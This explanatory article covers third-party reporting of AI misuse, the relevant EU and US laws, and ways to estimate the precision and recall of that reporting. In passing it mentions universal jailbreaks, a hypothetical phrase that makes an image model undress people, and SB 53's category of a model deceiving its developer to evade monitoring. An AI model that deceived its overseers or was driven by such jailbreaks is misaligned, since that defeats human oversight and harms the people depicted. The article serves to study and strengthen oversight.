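# Third-party reporting as a way to detect misuse of deployed AI systems

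## What a third-party report is and how it is handled

A third-party report is a report of suspected misuse of an AI system from anyone other than the person misusing it and the provider, which is the company that runs the system. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, for example, and Anthropic is the provider of Claude. Both can warn or ban account holders. Misuse means using the system to do harm, break the law or violate the provider's usage rules. Providers use software to scan what people type and what the model returns, but outsiders sometimes find misuse that the software has missed. Web hosts, search engines and social networks have handled outside reports for decades. Most of what researchers know about such reports comes from those services, particularly from copyright complaints in the United States and illegal-content complaints in the European Union.

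### One report, from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman hears from a colleague that a nude picture of her is circulating on an online image board. The picture is fake. A former coworker took her portrait from her employer's website and used an AI image model to remove her clothes. She does not know who did it, but a small logo in one corner of the picture names the company behind the model. She has no account with that company. She wants it to find the person responsible and stop him.

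She fills in a form on the company's website with a link to the picture, an explanation of what is wrong with it, and her name and email address, and ticks a box to confirm that all this is true. An automatic message acknowledges her report. Software then sorts the day's reports by subject and urgency, and hers goes to the people who handle sexual images.

A reviewer now has to check the report. The picture is plainly sexual, but the reviewer cannot tell from the image alone that it shows a real person, that she is that person, or that she never agreed to it, and may write back for proof. OpenAI's staff first test reported content against the company's own terms and policies, and consider the law only if the content passes and the reporter has alleged that it is illegal, according to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024. How closely a human reads any one report depends partly on how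 many the service receives. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), a summary of research on copyright complaints that included interviews with 29 online services, describes services where people still read the notices, typically dozens or hundreds a year, and others where machines process them in bulk. OpenAI uses both software and trained staff for reports about ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

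The next step is attribution, which means working out which provider's system and which account produced the picture. A web host rarely has trouble with this, because it can trace a page on its own servers to the account that posted it, but the AI company has only a link to somebody else's website. Its staff can check the file for a watermark or origin data, compare the picture with saved outputs, or search the logs for an upload of the same portrait. Any of these checks can fail. A screenshot loses the data in the file, cropping defeats a simple comparison, the company may have deleted the logs, and anyone can paste a company's logo onto a picture. If the man downloaded a freely available model and ran it on his own computer, there is no account to find.

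If the logs hold a match, the provider can read the man's other requests and may find that the picture is one of sixty. It then has to decide how to respond. OpenAI lists responses ranging from disabling a shared chat's link to closing the account, and chooses among them partly by the severity of the violation and the user's record. None of these responses removes the picture from the image board, so the woman must send a separate report to the board or its host to have it taken down.

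She may not learn the outcome. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, an English text with an Italian title dated July 2026, commits the company to telling reporters whether it took action, "as appropriate". The man can appeal to OpenAI through a form. Anthropic also has a form, but *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that he would have to log in with the banned account to reach it. Both forms are for people the company has acted against, so the woman can't use them if the company rejects her report. European law gives reporters a right to complain about such a decision, but only against some kinds of service.

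### Who reports, and what they can see

Victims see the harm and know whether they consented, but they seldom know which product the other person used and almost never know which account. Ordinary users of the same product see the answers they receive, the conversations other people publish, and the customised chatbots other people build.

Trusted flaggers are organisations whose notices online platforms in the EU must handle first. A national regulator accredits each one for particular subjects. The European Commission's register, *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, lists the Central Bank of Ireland for scams and fraud, ECPAT Sweden for the protection of minors, and the German organisation HateAid for, among other things, cyber violence against women. An organisation that receives complaints from many people can notice when forty of them describe the same fake investment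 advert, which no single victim could know.

Security firms examine malicious software, phishing pages and captured servers, and sometimes find logs that contain the attacker's prompts. Other AI companies see what the same person does on their own systems, and may have an email address or payment detail that a second company can look up. Researchers collect public posts in bulk, or test products to learn what they will produce. Journalists have sources, including victims who would not write to a company and insiders who are not allowed to talk. Police and regulators can seize devices and compel disclosure, and OpenAI and Anthropic each give them a separate way to make contact. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs authorities to an online portal for government requests, and Anthropic's *Point of Contact for Authorities and Regulators* gives them a dedicated email address.

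The provider sees nearly the opposite of what the victim sees. OpenAI's automated tools examine users' prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files. The company also compares uploaded images and video with a database of known child sexual abuse material, and automatically keeps a running history of each account's violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that the company analyses users' behaviour as well as their content. Anthropic's *System Trust Reporting* describes detection and monitoring by the company's Safeguards Team, which enforces its usage policy.

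All of this covers only what happens inside the product. A request for a polite letter telling a customer that the bank has locked his account looks like office work, and may be. But a recipient who has no account at that bank can tell that the letter is a fraud. In the woman's case, the man may have typed that the portrait was of himself and his wife and that she had agreed, and the log would contain nothing to show that this was false.

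### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both take reports through buttons in their products and forms on the web, and Anthropic also takes them by email, at an address given in its *Usage Policy*. OpenAI describes the buttons for each product separately, including those for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says that people can report a shared conversation without signing in. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* is addressed to any "user or member of the public".

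| Channel | What a person can report there | Open to someone without an account? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thumbs-down under a message | A reply in the person's own chat | Of no use to an outsider, who has no such chat |
| OpenAI: "Report conversation" on a shared link | A chat that another user has published | Yes |
| OpenAI: "Report" in a GPT's menu | The GPT, or a conversation with it | Only if the person can open the GPT |
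| OpenAI: content form on the web | A suspected breach of policy or law | Yes |
| Anthropic: thumbs-down under a message | A reply in the person's own chat | Of no use to an outsider, who has no such chat |
| Anthropic: "report" button on shared content | A chat that another user has published | Yes |
| Anthropic: forms on the web | Shared chats, and content that may breach usage policy or local law | Yes |
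| Anthropic: usersafety@anthropic.com | Inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs | Yes |

Copyright complaints have their own route at each company. Anthropic's *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property* offers a form or a postal address. Some products, such as ChatGPT Sites, have no report button, and OpenAI directs complaints about these sites to a web form. Contact addresses also change. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* gave an email address for people who thought the company had made a mistake, but the July version replaced it with the appeals form.

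Most of these channels start from a message or shared link on the provider's own service. The woman has neither, so the general web forms are her best chance. On its *Report Content* form, OpenAI asks for links "where available" and, if the reporter thinks the content is illegal, for the specific law. It warns that it may be unable to act on a report with too little information. She can supply the address of the image board and describe what happened, but she doesn't have the details that would help the company most, which are the prompt, the time of the request and the name of the account.

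Anthropic also separates reports about people from reports about the model. A flaw report says that an AI system itself behaves unsafely, whoever is using it. The company takes these by email and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. It has another form for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's safety measures across many harmful requests. The form covers those that draw out information about biological threats. Reports about people and reports about the model need different evidence and lead to different remedies. Someone who discovers that a certain phrase makes an image model undress people in photographs has found a flaw. Anthropic or any other provider can test the phrase in a minute, without a victim or suspect to investigate, and fix the flaw by changing the model or its filters. The woman is reporting misuse, so the provider has to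 establish what one person did on one occasion. Her report might also lead the company to the phrase, if it finds the man's prompts.

### Notice and takedown, notice and action

Many of the reports that researchers have studied are notices, which ask a service to act on specific content, usually under a law that prescribes what the notice must contain. Two legal models for these notices matter most.

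In the United States, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) sets up a notice-and-takedown system for copyright only. It protects online services from paying damages for their users' infringements if the services cooperate with copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure. The owner or an agent sends a signed notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the infringing copy and includes contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" and notify the user who posted it. The user can respond with a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The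 host must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the original sender reports having sued.

No judge reviews the claim before the material comes down, and the host doesn't have to decide who is right. The host may ignore a notice, but it then gives up its legal protection and risks being held liable in court. To keep the protection, services must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so a user who receives repeated notices can lose their account as well as the files.

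This procedure is nearly useless to the woman. The Copyright Office's view is that a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it is most likely not the copyright owner and so cannot send a notice. Her employer or its photographer probably owns the portrait. The Office refers people in her position to privacy law, state revenge porn laws and the website's own terms of service.

The European model, called notice and action, comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online services. Under Article 16, anyone may send a notice about any kind of illegal content, whether or not it concerns them. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires hosting services to provide an easy electronic way to submit four things: the reasons for thinking the content illegal, its exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement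 of good faith. Senders may leave out their names when they report child sexual abuse material. *How can I report to platforms?*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, notes that complaints about content that only breaks a platform's own rules usually go through a different form.

A service that receives a notice under Article 16 of the DSA must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. If a diligent host could see from the notice, without detailed legal study, that the content is illegal, the law treats the host as knowing about it, and the host can become liable if it does nothing. A user who loses content or an account receives a statement of reasons. In it, the service must disclose whether it acted on a notice or through own-initiative moderation, the DSA's term for action taken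 without an official order or a notice. The statement includes the name of the person who complained only where strictly necessary.

If the service is an online platform, meaning one that spreads users' content to the public, both sides can then complain to it free of charge for at least six months, and it may not decide the complaint using software alone. Either side can also go to a certified outside dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service or an online platform is a separate legal question.

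Article 22 of the DSA adds trusted flaggers. To become one, an organisation applies to the regulator in its own EU country and must show that it is expert at detecting illegal content, independent of platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective in its work. Once accredited, it gets priority for notices within its field on every platform the article covers, across the whole EU. Each year it must publish how many notices it sent and what the platforms did about them. Accreditation only speeds up the handling of notices, and the platform alone decides whether to remove the content. Platforms may also keep voluntary flagger schemes, which are their own priority channels and don't require legal accreditation. Many of these are older than the DSA.

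### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well any of these channels works. Precision is the share of reports, or of the actions that follow from them, that concern real violations. Recall is the share of all real violations that the channel finds.

Suppose a provider receives ten reports, each about a different account. Seven of the accounts broke the rules, and the other three reports were mistaken or false. The precision of the reports is 7/10, or 70%. The provider bans eight of the accounts, six that broke the rules and two that didn't, so the precision of its actions is 6/8, or 75%. The two wrongful bans are over-removal, which means action against lawful or permitted content or accounts because of a mistaken or false report.

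Suppose 35 accounts broke the rules that week. The reports pointed to seven of them, so recall is 7/35, or 20%. The provider could raise precision by requiring a screenshot of the prompt with every report, but it would turn away nearly every victim, and recall would fall.

Anyone with time and access to the evidence can estimate precision by checking a sample of reports. Estimating recall requires the figure of 35, which providers don't know because they have no list of the violations that nobody noticed. The number of reports can't replace that figure, since forty people may accurately report the same fake picture, which is only one violation.

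## Which AI services the reporting laws cover

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a woman who reports a fake picture of herself to an image board has a right to a decision from the board. Whether she has the same right against the company whose AI made the picture depends on what kind of service the company runs, and lawyers disagree about how to classify it.

### The categories of the Digital Services Act

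The DSA applies only to intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. The text published by the Council of the European Union defines three kinds. A mere conduit service transmits information, as an internet access provider does. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". A recipient is anyone who uses the service, so a cloud drive is a hosting service because it stores files for its users.

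An online platform is a hosting service that, at its users' request, also makes their information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The definition excludes services whose public part is only a minor and purely ancillary feature, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The DSA classes search engines as intermediary services but doesn't specify which of the three kinds they are.

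Article 16, on notice and action, and Article 18 both bind every hosting service, however small. Article 18 requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the police, and an outside report could raise that suspicion. The right to complain about a decision, access to an outside dispute body and the priority for trusted flaggers under Article 22 apply only to online platforms. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from those platform duties unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. A small start-up that lets users publish AI images would therefore have to process a notice from HateAid, but would not have to give it priority.

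A search engine has to take notices under Article 16 only if it is also a hosting service.

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission designates them as "very large".

### What the designation of ChatGPT adds

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. However, a company spokesperson used narrower wording, telling PYMNTS for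 *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA".

The user figures are also for search. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. For the six months to 30 September 2026, OpenAI put the number at 185.6 million. Most chatbots are far below the threshold. In *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, DuckDuckGo estimates that its chatbot Duck.ai had 0.6 million monthly EU users in mid-2026, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate.

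OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights and elections. It must also pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm it chooses, publish moderation reports twice a year, and give vetted researchers access to internal data.

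None of this creates a new way to report misuse, but some of it could show how well the existing ways work. The audits cover the DSA's general duties as well as the additional ones, so an auditor would have to examine how OpenAI handles notices wherever Article 16 applies to it. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A team could request a sample of reports, with the action that followed each one, and estimate their precision, though it may wait a long time for the data. According to PPC Land, the German regulator had received eight applications for such access by the end of 2025, and the applicants had withdrawn six.

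The designation does not by itself require ChatGPT to give trusted flaggers priority, because Article 22 binds online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day, so Reddit must prioritize a notice from HateAid about a Reddit post. OpenAI must prioritize a notice from HateAid about a ChatGPT conversation only if the relevant part of ChatGPT is an online platform in its own right. Otherwise, OpenAI can choose whether to do so. The Commission still has some leverage, because Article 35 lists cooperation with trusted flaggers among the measures a very large search engine can take to reduce its risks.

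OpenAI already follows some of these rules without settling which bind it. It offers a form for illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI includes notices from trusted flaggers among those it reports and tells users that they can challenge certain decisions under Article 20, which sets a duty for platforms. The letter covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the video generator Sora 1 and a developer forum. The forum is a message board, so it is plainly a platform. OpenAI doesn't specify which duties it accepts for each of the other products, or whether it handles trusted flaggers' notices first.

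### Whether a chatbot hosts anything

The doubt about chatbots comes from the definition of hosting, which requires the user to provide the information. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who prompt a model request text but can hardly be said to provide it, since the model produces it. They relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2011 ruling in a case about eBay, which held that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the content is much less neutral than that. In October 2025 the law professor Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to him to be a conduit, a cache or a host.

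In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) concede that a model's output does not meet the definition of a hosting service, but they argue that ChatGPT is still one because it stores other things that users provide. Users type the prompts and expect to find old conversations when they come back, so by using the service they implicitly ask OpenAI to keep those conversations. The case is stronger for custom GPTs, whose builders upload files and write instructions, and expect both to stay in place until they delete them.

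Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries to personalise results, though they acknowledge that scholars have no consensus on this. If they are right, Article 16 applies to ChatGPT as a search engine, whether or not its chats count as hosting.

Even if Lorente and Gardhouse are right about prompts, that helps the woman less than it seems to. The man provided her portrait and a request to undress her in it. The portrait is an ordinary photograph from her employer's website, and the illegal picture is the output, which Lorente and Gardhouse leave outside the definition. His request might itself be illegal content, because the DSA's definition of that term includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity". But she has never seen the request, and she can't give its exact location, which a notice needs, because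 it is in a stranger's private account. The company may still investigate if she uses its form.

Two other lawyers, Bassini and Palumbo, accept that the DSA fits generative AI badly but want to apply it anyway. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), they describe a bargain in which AI companies would take on duties such as risk assessments and working with trusted flaggers. In return, their models' output would count as third-party content, for which a host is not liable until it knows about it. They think it would be paradoxical to apply these duties to a chatbot built into a social network but not to a standalone one.

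Outside reports would matter more under this bargain. The DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to look for illegal content, so a host may not know about it until it receives a clear notice. If the law instead treats the AI company as the author of the picture, the company can be liable even if no one complains, and the woman's report is mainly evidence.

The European Commission has left open the wider question of whether AI systems are intermediary services under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It wrote in *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) that they "may also be considered to provide intermediary services". It also pointed to Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders. The EU's General Court upheld Zalando's designation as a very large platform in September 2025, so a company can't escape the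 DSA just because some of the content is its own. The comparison is imperfect because a shopper can tell Zalando's listings from another trader's, while a chatbot's answer may combine a user's words, facts from a website and material the model made up in one sentence. The Commission has to evaluate the DSA by 17 November 2027 and expects that it may have to revisit the definitions then.

### Private chats, shared chats and Grok on X

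The rules that cover a fake picture can depend on where it appears. If the man makes it in a private chat with a standalone chatbot and downloads it, the chatbot has published nothing, so neither Article 22 nor the DSA's complaint procedure applies. Article 16 applies only if the chatbot is a hosting service. OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT might still cover such chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must also assess "related systems" and see a case for treating the chat function as one.

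If he instead shares the conversation through a link, he has asked the company to make a particular item available to others, and the woman can copy its address into a notice. But Lorente and Gardhouse do not regard shared chats as dissemination to the public, because a reader needs the link and ChatGPT has no public directory or search function for them. On that view, the shared chat is hosted but is not on a platform. She could send a notice and would be owed a decision, but she would have no right under the DSA to the free complaint procedure if OpenAI rejected her notice.

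Any registered user can search for and open a custom GPT that its builder lists publicly. In Lorente and Gardhouse's view, this makes that part of ChatGPT an online platform. If they are right, trusted flaggers have had priority there since before the designation. OpenAI could reply that the catalogue of GPTs is a minor and purely ancillary feature of ChatGPT. That would be hard to argue, because the catalogue has its own rankings and a staff-picked section, but the Commission's published reasoning on ChatGPT does not address the point.

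*Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) describes several forms of Grok, xAI's chatbot: a standalone website and app, a private chatbot inside the social network X, and a public X account that people can tag in a post to request an image. Pictures posted by that account appear on X, which is a very large online platform. Anyone can send X a notice with the address of the post, and notices from trusted flaggers get priority. This reporting process doesn't cover a picture made in the standalone app that stays on the user's phone.

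Building Grok into X also changes X's duties for the chatbot itself. Yaşar argues that Grok may well be a related system of X, in which case X has to assess the risks of the chatbot and the model behind it as well as remove posts. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, after Grok's public account had posted sexualised pictures of real people. A Commission source quoted by Stieffatre (2026), in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, said that if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is, "the conclusion would have been different".

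X may also have a weaker defence against liability for those pictures than for its users' own uploads. A host loses its protection if the user who provided the content acts under the host's authority or control, and xAI, which runs the Grok account, bought X in March 2025.

Users who think a service has broken the DSA can complain to their national regulator. This right belongs to recipients of the service, so the woman could probably complain about an image board she has visited, but perhaps not about an AI company whose product she has never opened. Germany's regulator acted on only 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year, according to PPC Land.

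### Serious incidents: the EU code of practice and California's SB 53

Two newer sets of rules deal with AI directly. Both concern grave events and mainly require AI companies to report them to the authorities.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to at the time, but the Act's reporting duty applies whether or not a provider signs. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.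 Under the code, a provider must make its first report within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm.

A company may well learn of an incident from outsiders. The code lists police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases as sources for finding incidents. It also calls on companies to make it easier for users, businesses that build on the model and other third parties to report what they know, either to the company or to the authorities, but it does not give them a right to a reply. One fake nude could conceivably qualify as a serious incident if it gravely damaged the mental health of the woman depicted, but somebody would first have to trace the image to the model.

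California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a system that AI developers and members of the public can use to report a "critical safety incident". A report must include the date of the incident, a short, plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of its model.

Very little qualifies. The law covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and four kinds of event:

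- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

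A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because an AI system helped someone with a biological weapon. A faked portrait, a romance scam or a phishing campaign against a hospital would nearly always fall below these thresholds.

Developers normally report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it, and the Office must review those reports. It may also review reports from the public, but it isn't required to do so, to reply to the sender or to pass the report on to the developer. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel, and must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. A security researcher outside the company who found the same problem would have no right to either.

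### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The most useful American law for the woman's actual problem is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a federal crime, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images on request. The request comes from the person in the picture or someone she authorises, unlike a copyright notice.

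Her request must be in writing and signed. It must include enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith she did not consent to its publication, and her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements and can seek civil penalties.

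The Act has fewer safeguards against mistaken or false requests than the copyright procedure. The sender does not have to declare anything under penalty of perjury, and the person who posted the image has no right to send a counter-notice. Platforms have two days to act, and they have good reason to delete in doubtful cases because they risk a penalty for leaving an unlawful image up but are not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith.

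The duty falls on websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for content from users, and on those whose regular business includes publishing intimate images without consent. The image board is clearly covered. A general-purpose chatbot that returns a picture to one person in a private chat is hard to describe as a forum, but a service where people make AI images and post them to a public gallery looks much more like one. Where the Act applies, it requires the service to remove the picture, but it does not require anyone to find or close the account used to make it, or to tell the AI company. The company could therefore remain unaware of a user whose pictures other websites repeatedly remove.

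| Route | Who may report | What | To whom | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 | Anyone | Illegal content at an exact location | The hosting service | The host must confirm receipt and give its decision; lawyers dispute whether this covers private chats |
| DSA, Article 22 | Trusted flaggers, within their field | Illegal content at an exact location | The online platform, unless it is exempt as a small firm | The platform, ahead of other notices |
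| DSA, complaint to a regulator | Users of the service, or a body acting for them | A provider's breach of the DSA | The national regulator | The regulator must assess the complaint |
| EU code of practice | Users, businesses building on the model, other third parties | Information about a serious incident | The AI company or the authorities | Nobody owes the reporter an answer; the company must report the incident to the AI Office |
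| SB 53, public channel | Anyone | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody; the Office may review the report |
| SB 53, internal channel | Employees who work on these risks | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Their employer, if it is a large developer | The developer, with monthly updates |
| Take It Down Act | The person shown, or someone she authorises | An intimate image published without consent | The platform that carries it | The platform must remove the image within 48 hours |

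## Theory: what outsiders can see and what a report is worth

A legal right to report misuse helps only people who have noticed it and know which company to write to. For an outside report to stop misuse, the harm must be visible outside the provider's systems, and someone must recognise it as the work of AI, attribute it to the right provider and report it. The provider must then act on the report.

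### The detection chain

The recall of outside reporting is the product of the chances of these five steps:

recall = P(visible) × P(recognised) × P(attributed) × P(reported) × P(acted on)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed every earlier step. P(reported), for example, is the share of cases that somebody reports among those where somebody knows which company's system the offender used. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 cases of misuse at each step.

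| Step | Chance of success | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Visible outside the provider | 0.4 | 400 |
| Recognised as AI-made | 0.5 | 200 |
| Attributed to the right provider | 0.5 | 100 |
| Reported | 0.2 | 20 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 10 |

Recall is 1%, although four of the five steps succeed at least 40% of the time. The weakest step, reporting, offers the most room for improvement. If somebody reported every case that reached this fourth step, the total would rise from 10 to 50. If the provider instead acted on every correct report, the total would rise to 20. A perfectly reliable watermark that any viewer could read would improve both recognition and attribution, raising the total to 40.

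These figures are for single cases, but providers act against accounts. If a man made sixty fake pictures and each independently had a 1% chance of leading the provider to his account, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a man who crops the logo off one picture is likely to crop it off all of them. Even so, outside reports should catch prolific offenders more often than someone who makes a single picture of a classmate.

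People who try to report misuse may still be unable to complete the form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes a standard form with fields for the name and version of each AI model involved, which a victim will rarely know. Researchers who find a flaw in a model can have plenty of detail but nowhere to send it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies on reporting security flaws, found that only a minority explicitly accepted reports of harmful output.

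### Images, scams, propaganda, malware and weapons

Outsiders can report a fake intimate image only if its maker posts it or sends it to someone. A woman who finds herself in one on an image board knows it is fake because she never posed for it, but tracing it to its source is hard, and it has already done some harm by the time she reports it. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, counted more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users attempting to generate child sexual abuse material with AI. The provider of an AI product can see such attempts within it, but the public can't.

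Scams are highly visible because they have to reach their victims. Someone who loses money to a fake bank letter soon learns that it was a fraud. But a letter written by a chatbot reads much like one from a competent human swindler, and the victim has little reason to care which it was. She complains to her bank or the police, and the AI company is unlikely to hear about the letter unless some organisation collects many such complaints and notices signs of automation.

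Influence campaigns also happen in public, but each post looks like one person's opinion. A researcher who collects posts in bulk may notice two hundred accounts with the same habits, which an ordinary reader would miss. Plain text doesn't show which model wrote it, so attribution usually depends on the provider's help. If the researcher sends the exact wording of fifty posts, the provider can search its logs for matching outputs. A failed search proves little, because the operators may have reworded the text or used another company's model.

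Malware sometimes contains the evidence needed for attribution. Some malicious programs call a commercial AI model while they run, which requires an API key, a code that identifies the account to charge. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, a shared collection of suspicious files, for keys in the formats that particular providers use. The researchers found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers also searched for prompts written into the code, which led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this type.

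A provider that receives such a key can look up the account and revoke the key, which cuts the malware off from the model. The account holder may be innocent, since criminals also steal keys. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write a malicious program and then runs it without further help from the model, the code contains no key.

Outside reports are least useful against someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. The conversation is private, and outsiders may see nothing until the person buys materials or attacks. A friend might see the screen, or police might seize the phone in another investigation, but the provider can't count on that. To prevent the harm, it has to rely almost entirely on its own monitoring and the model's refusals. Outsiders can still send flaw reports if they find that the model gives dangerous answers.

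### How much a report proves

When a reviewer upholds a report, the chance that it is true depends on the reviewer's accuracy and on how many of the incoming reports were true in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let p be the share of incoming reports that are true, s the share of true reports that the reviewer upholds, and f the share of false reports that the reviewer upholds by mistake. Then:

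precision after review = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. The next table compares 1,000 reports from a poor channel with 1,000 from a good one.

| | 5% of reports true | 60% of reports true |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 50 | 600 |
| False reports | 950 | 400 |
| True reports upheld | 45 | 540 |
| False reports upheld | 95 | 40 |
| Precision after review | 45/140 = 32% | 540/580 = 93% |

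The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. Two-thirds of the upheld reports in the poor channel are false because the reviewer had so many false reports to misjudge.

This reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a report is true by s/f, which is 9, so a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 9 to 19. To reach 90% precision from the same 5% chance, approval would have to multiply the odds by 171, so a reviewer who still caught 90% of true cases could uphold only about one false report in 190. Approval by a second, equally good reviewer would raise precision to 81%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently, and they will often both believe the same convincing forgery.

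Reports from a poor channel can still be worth reading. If one account in 10,000 makes fake nudes, a random account has a 0.01% chance of being an offender. An account named in a report from the poor channel has a 5% chance before review, which is 500 times higher. That could justify checking the account's logs but not banning it. If a provider considers a wrongful ban three times as bad as leaving an offender active, it should ban only when the chance of guilt exceeds 75%. The logs can settle many doubtful cases, since an uploaded portrait followed by a request to undress it is far stronger evidence than anything most reporters can supply. But the provider can check the logs only if it can identify the account.

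### Estimating the misuse that nobody found

The detection chain shows why recall may be low, but to measure recall, a provider needs to know how much misuse neither it nor outsiders caught. Public incident lists don't provide that number. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that carry out tasks, states that its counts reflect who publishes and do not estimate how common incidents are. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which ranks the risks of language-model software, assumes recall of about 1% for the 16 of 20 categories that had no direct measurement in one part of its data. When recall is this low, a small change in the assumption greatly changes the estimate. Ten recorded cases imply 1,000 real ones if recall is 1%, but 500 if it is 2%.

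Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first used it in the 1890s to count plaice in a Danish fjord. A biologist marks a first catch of fish, releases it, and sees what share of a second catch has marks. For misuse, the provider's internal detections can serve as one list and outside reports as the other.

Suppose internal monitoring finds 200 violating accounts and outsiders find 50, of which 40 are on both lists. The provider had therefore found 40 of the outsiders' 50, or 80%. If those 50 are typical of all violating accounts, the provider found 80% of the total, so the total is 200/0.8 = 250. In general:

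estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

The two lists together contain 210 accounts, so an estimated 40 escaped both. The estimated recall of outside reports is 50/250, or 20%.

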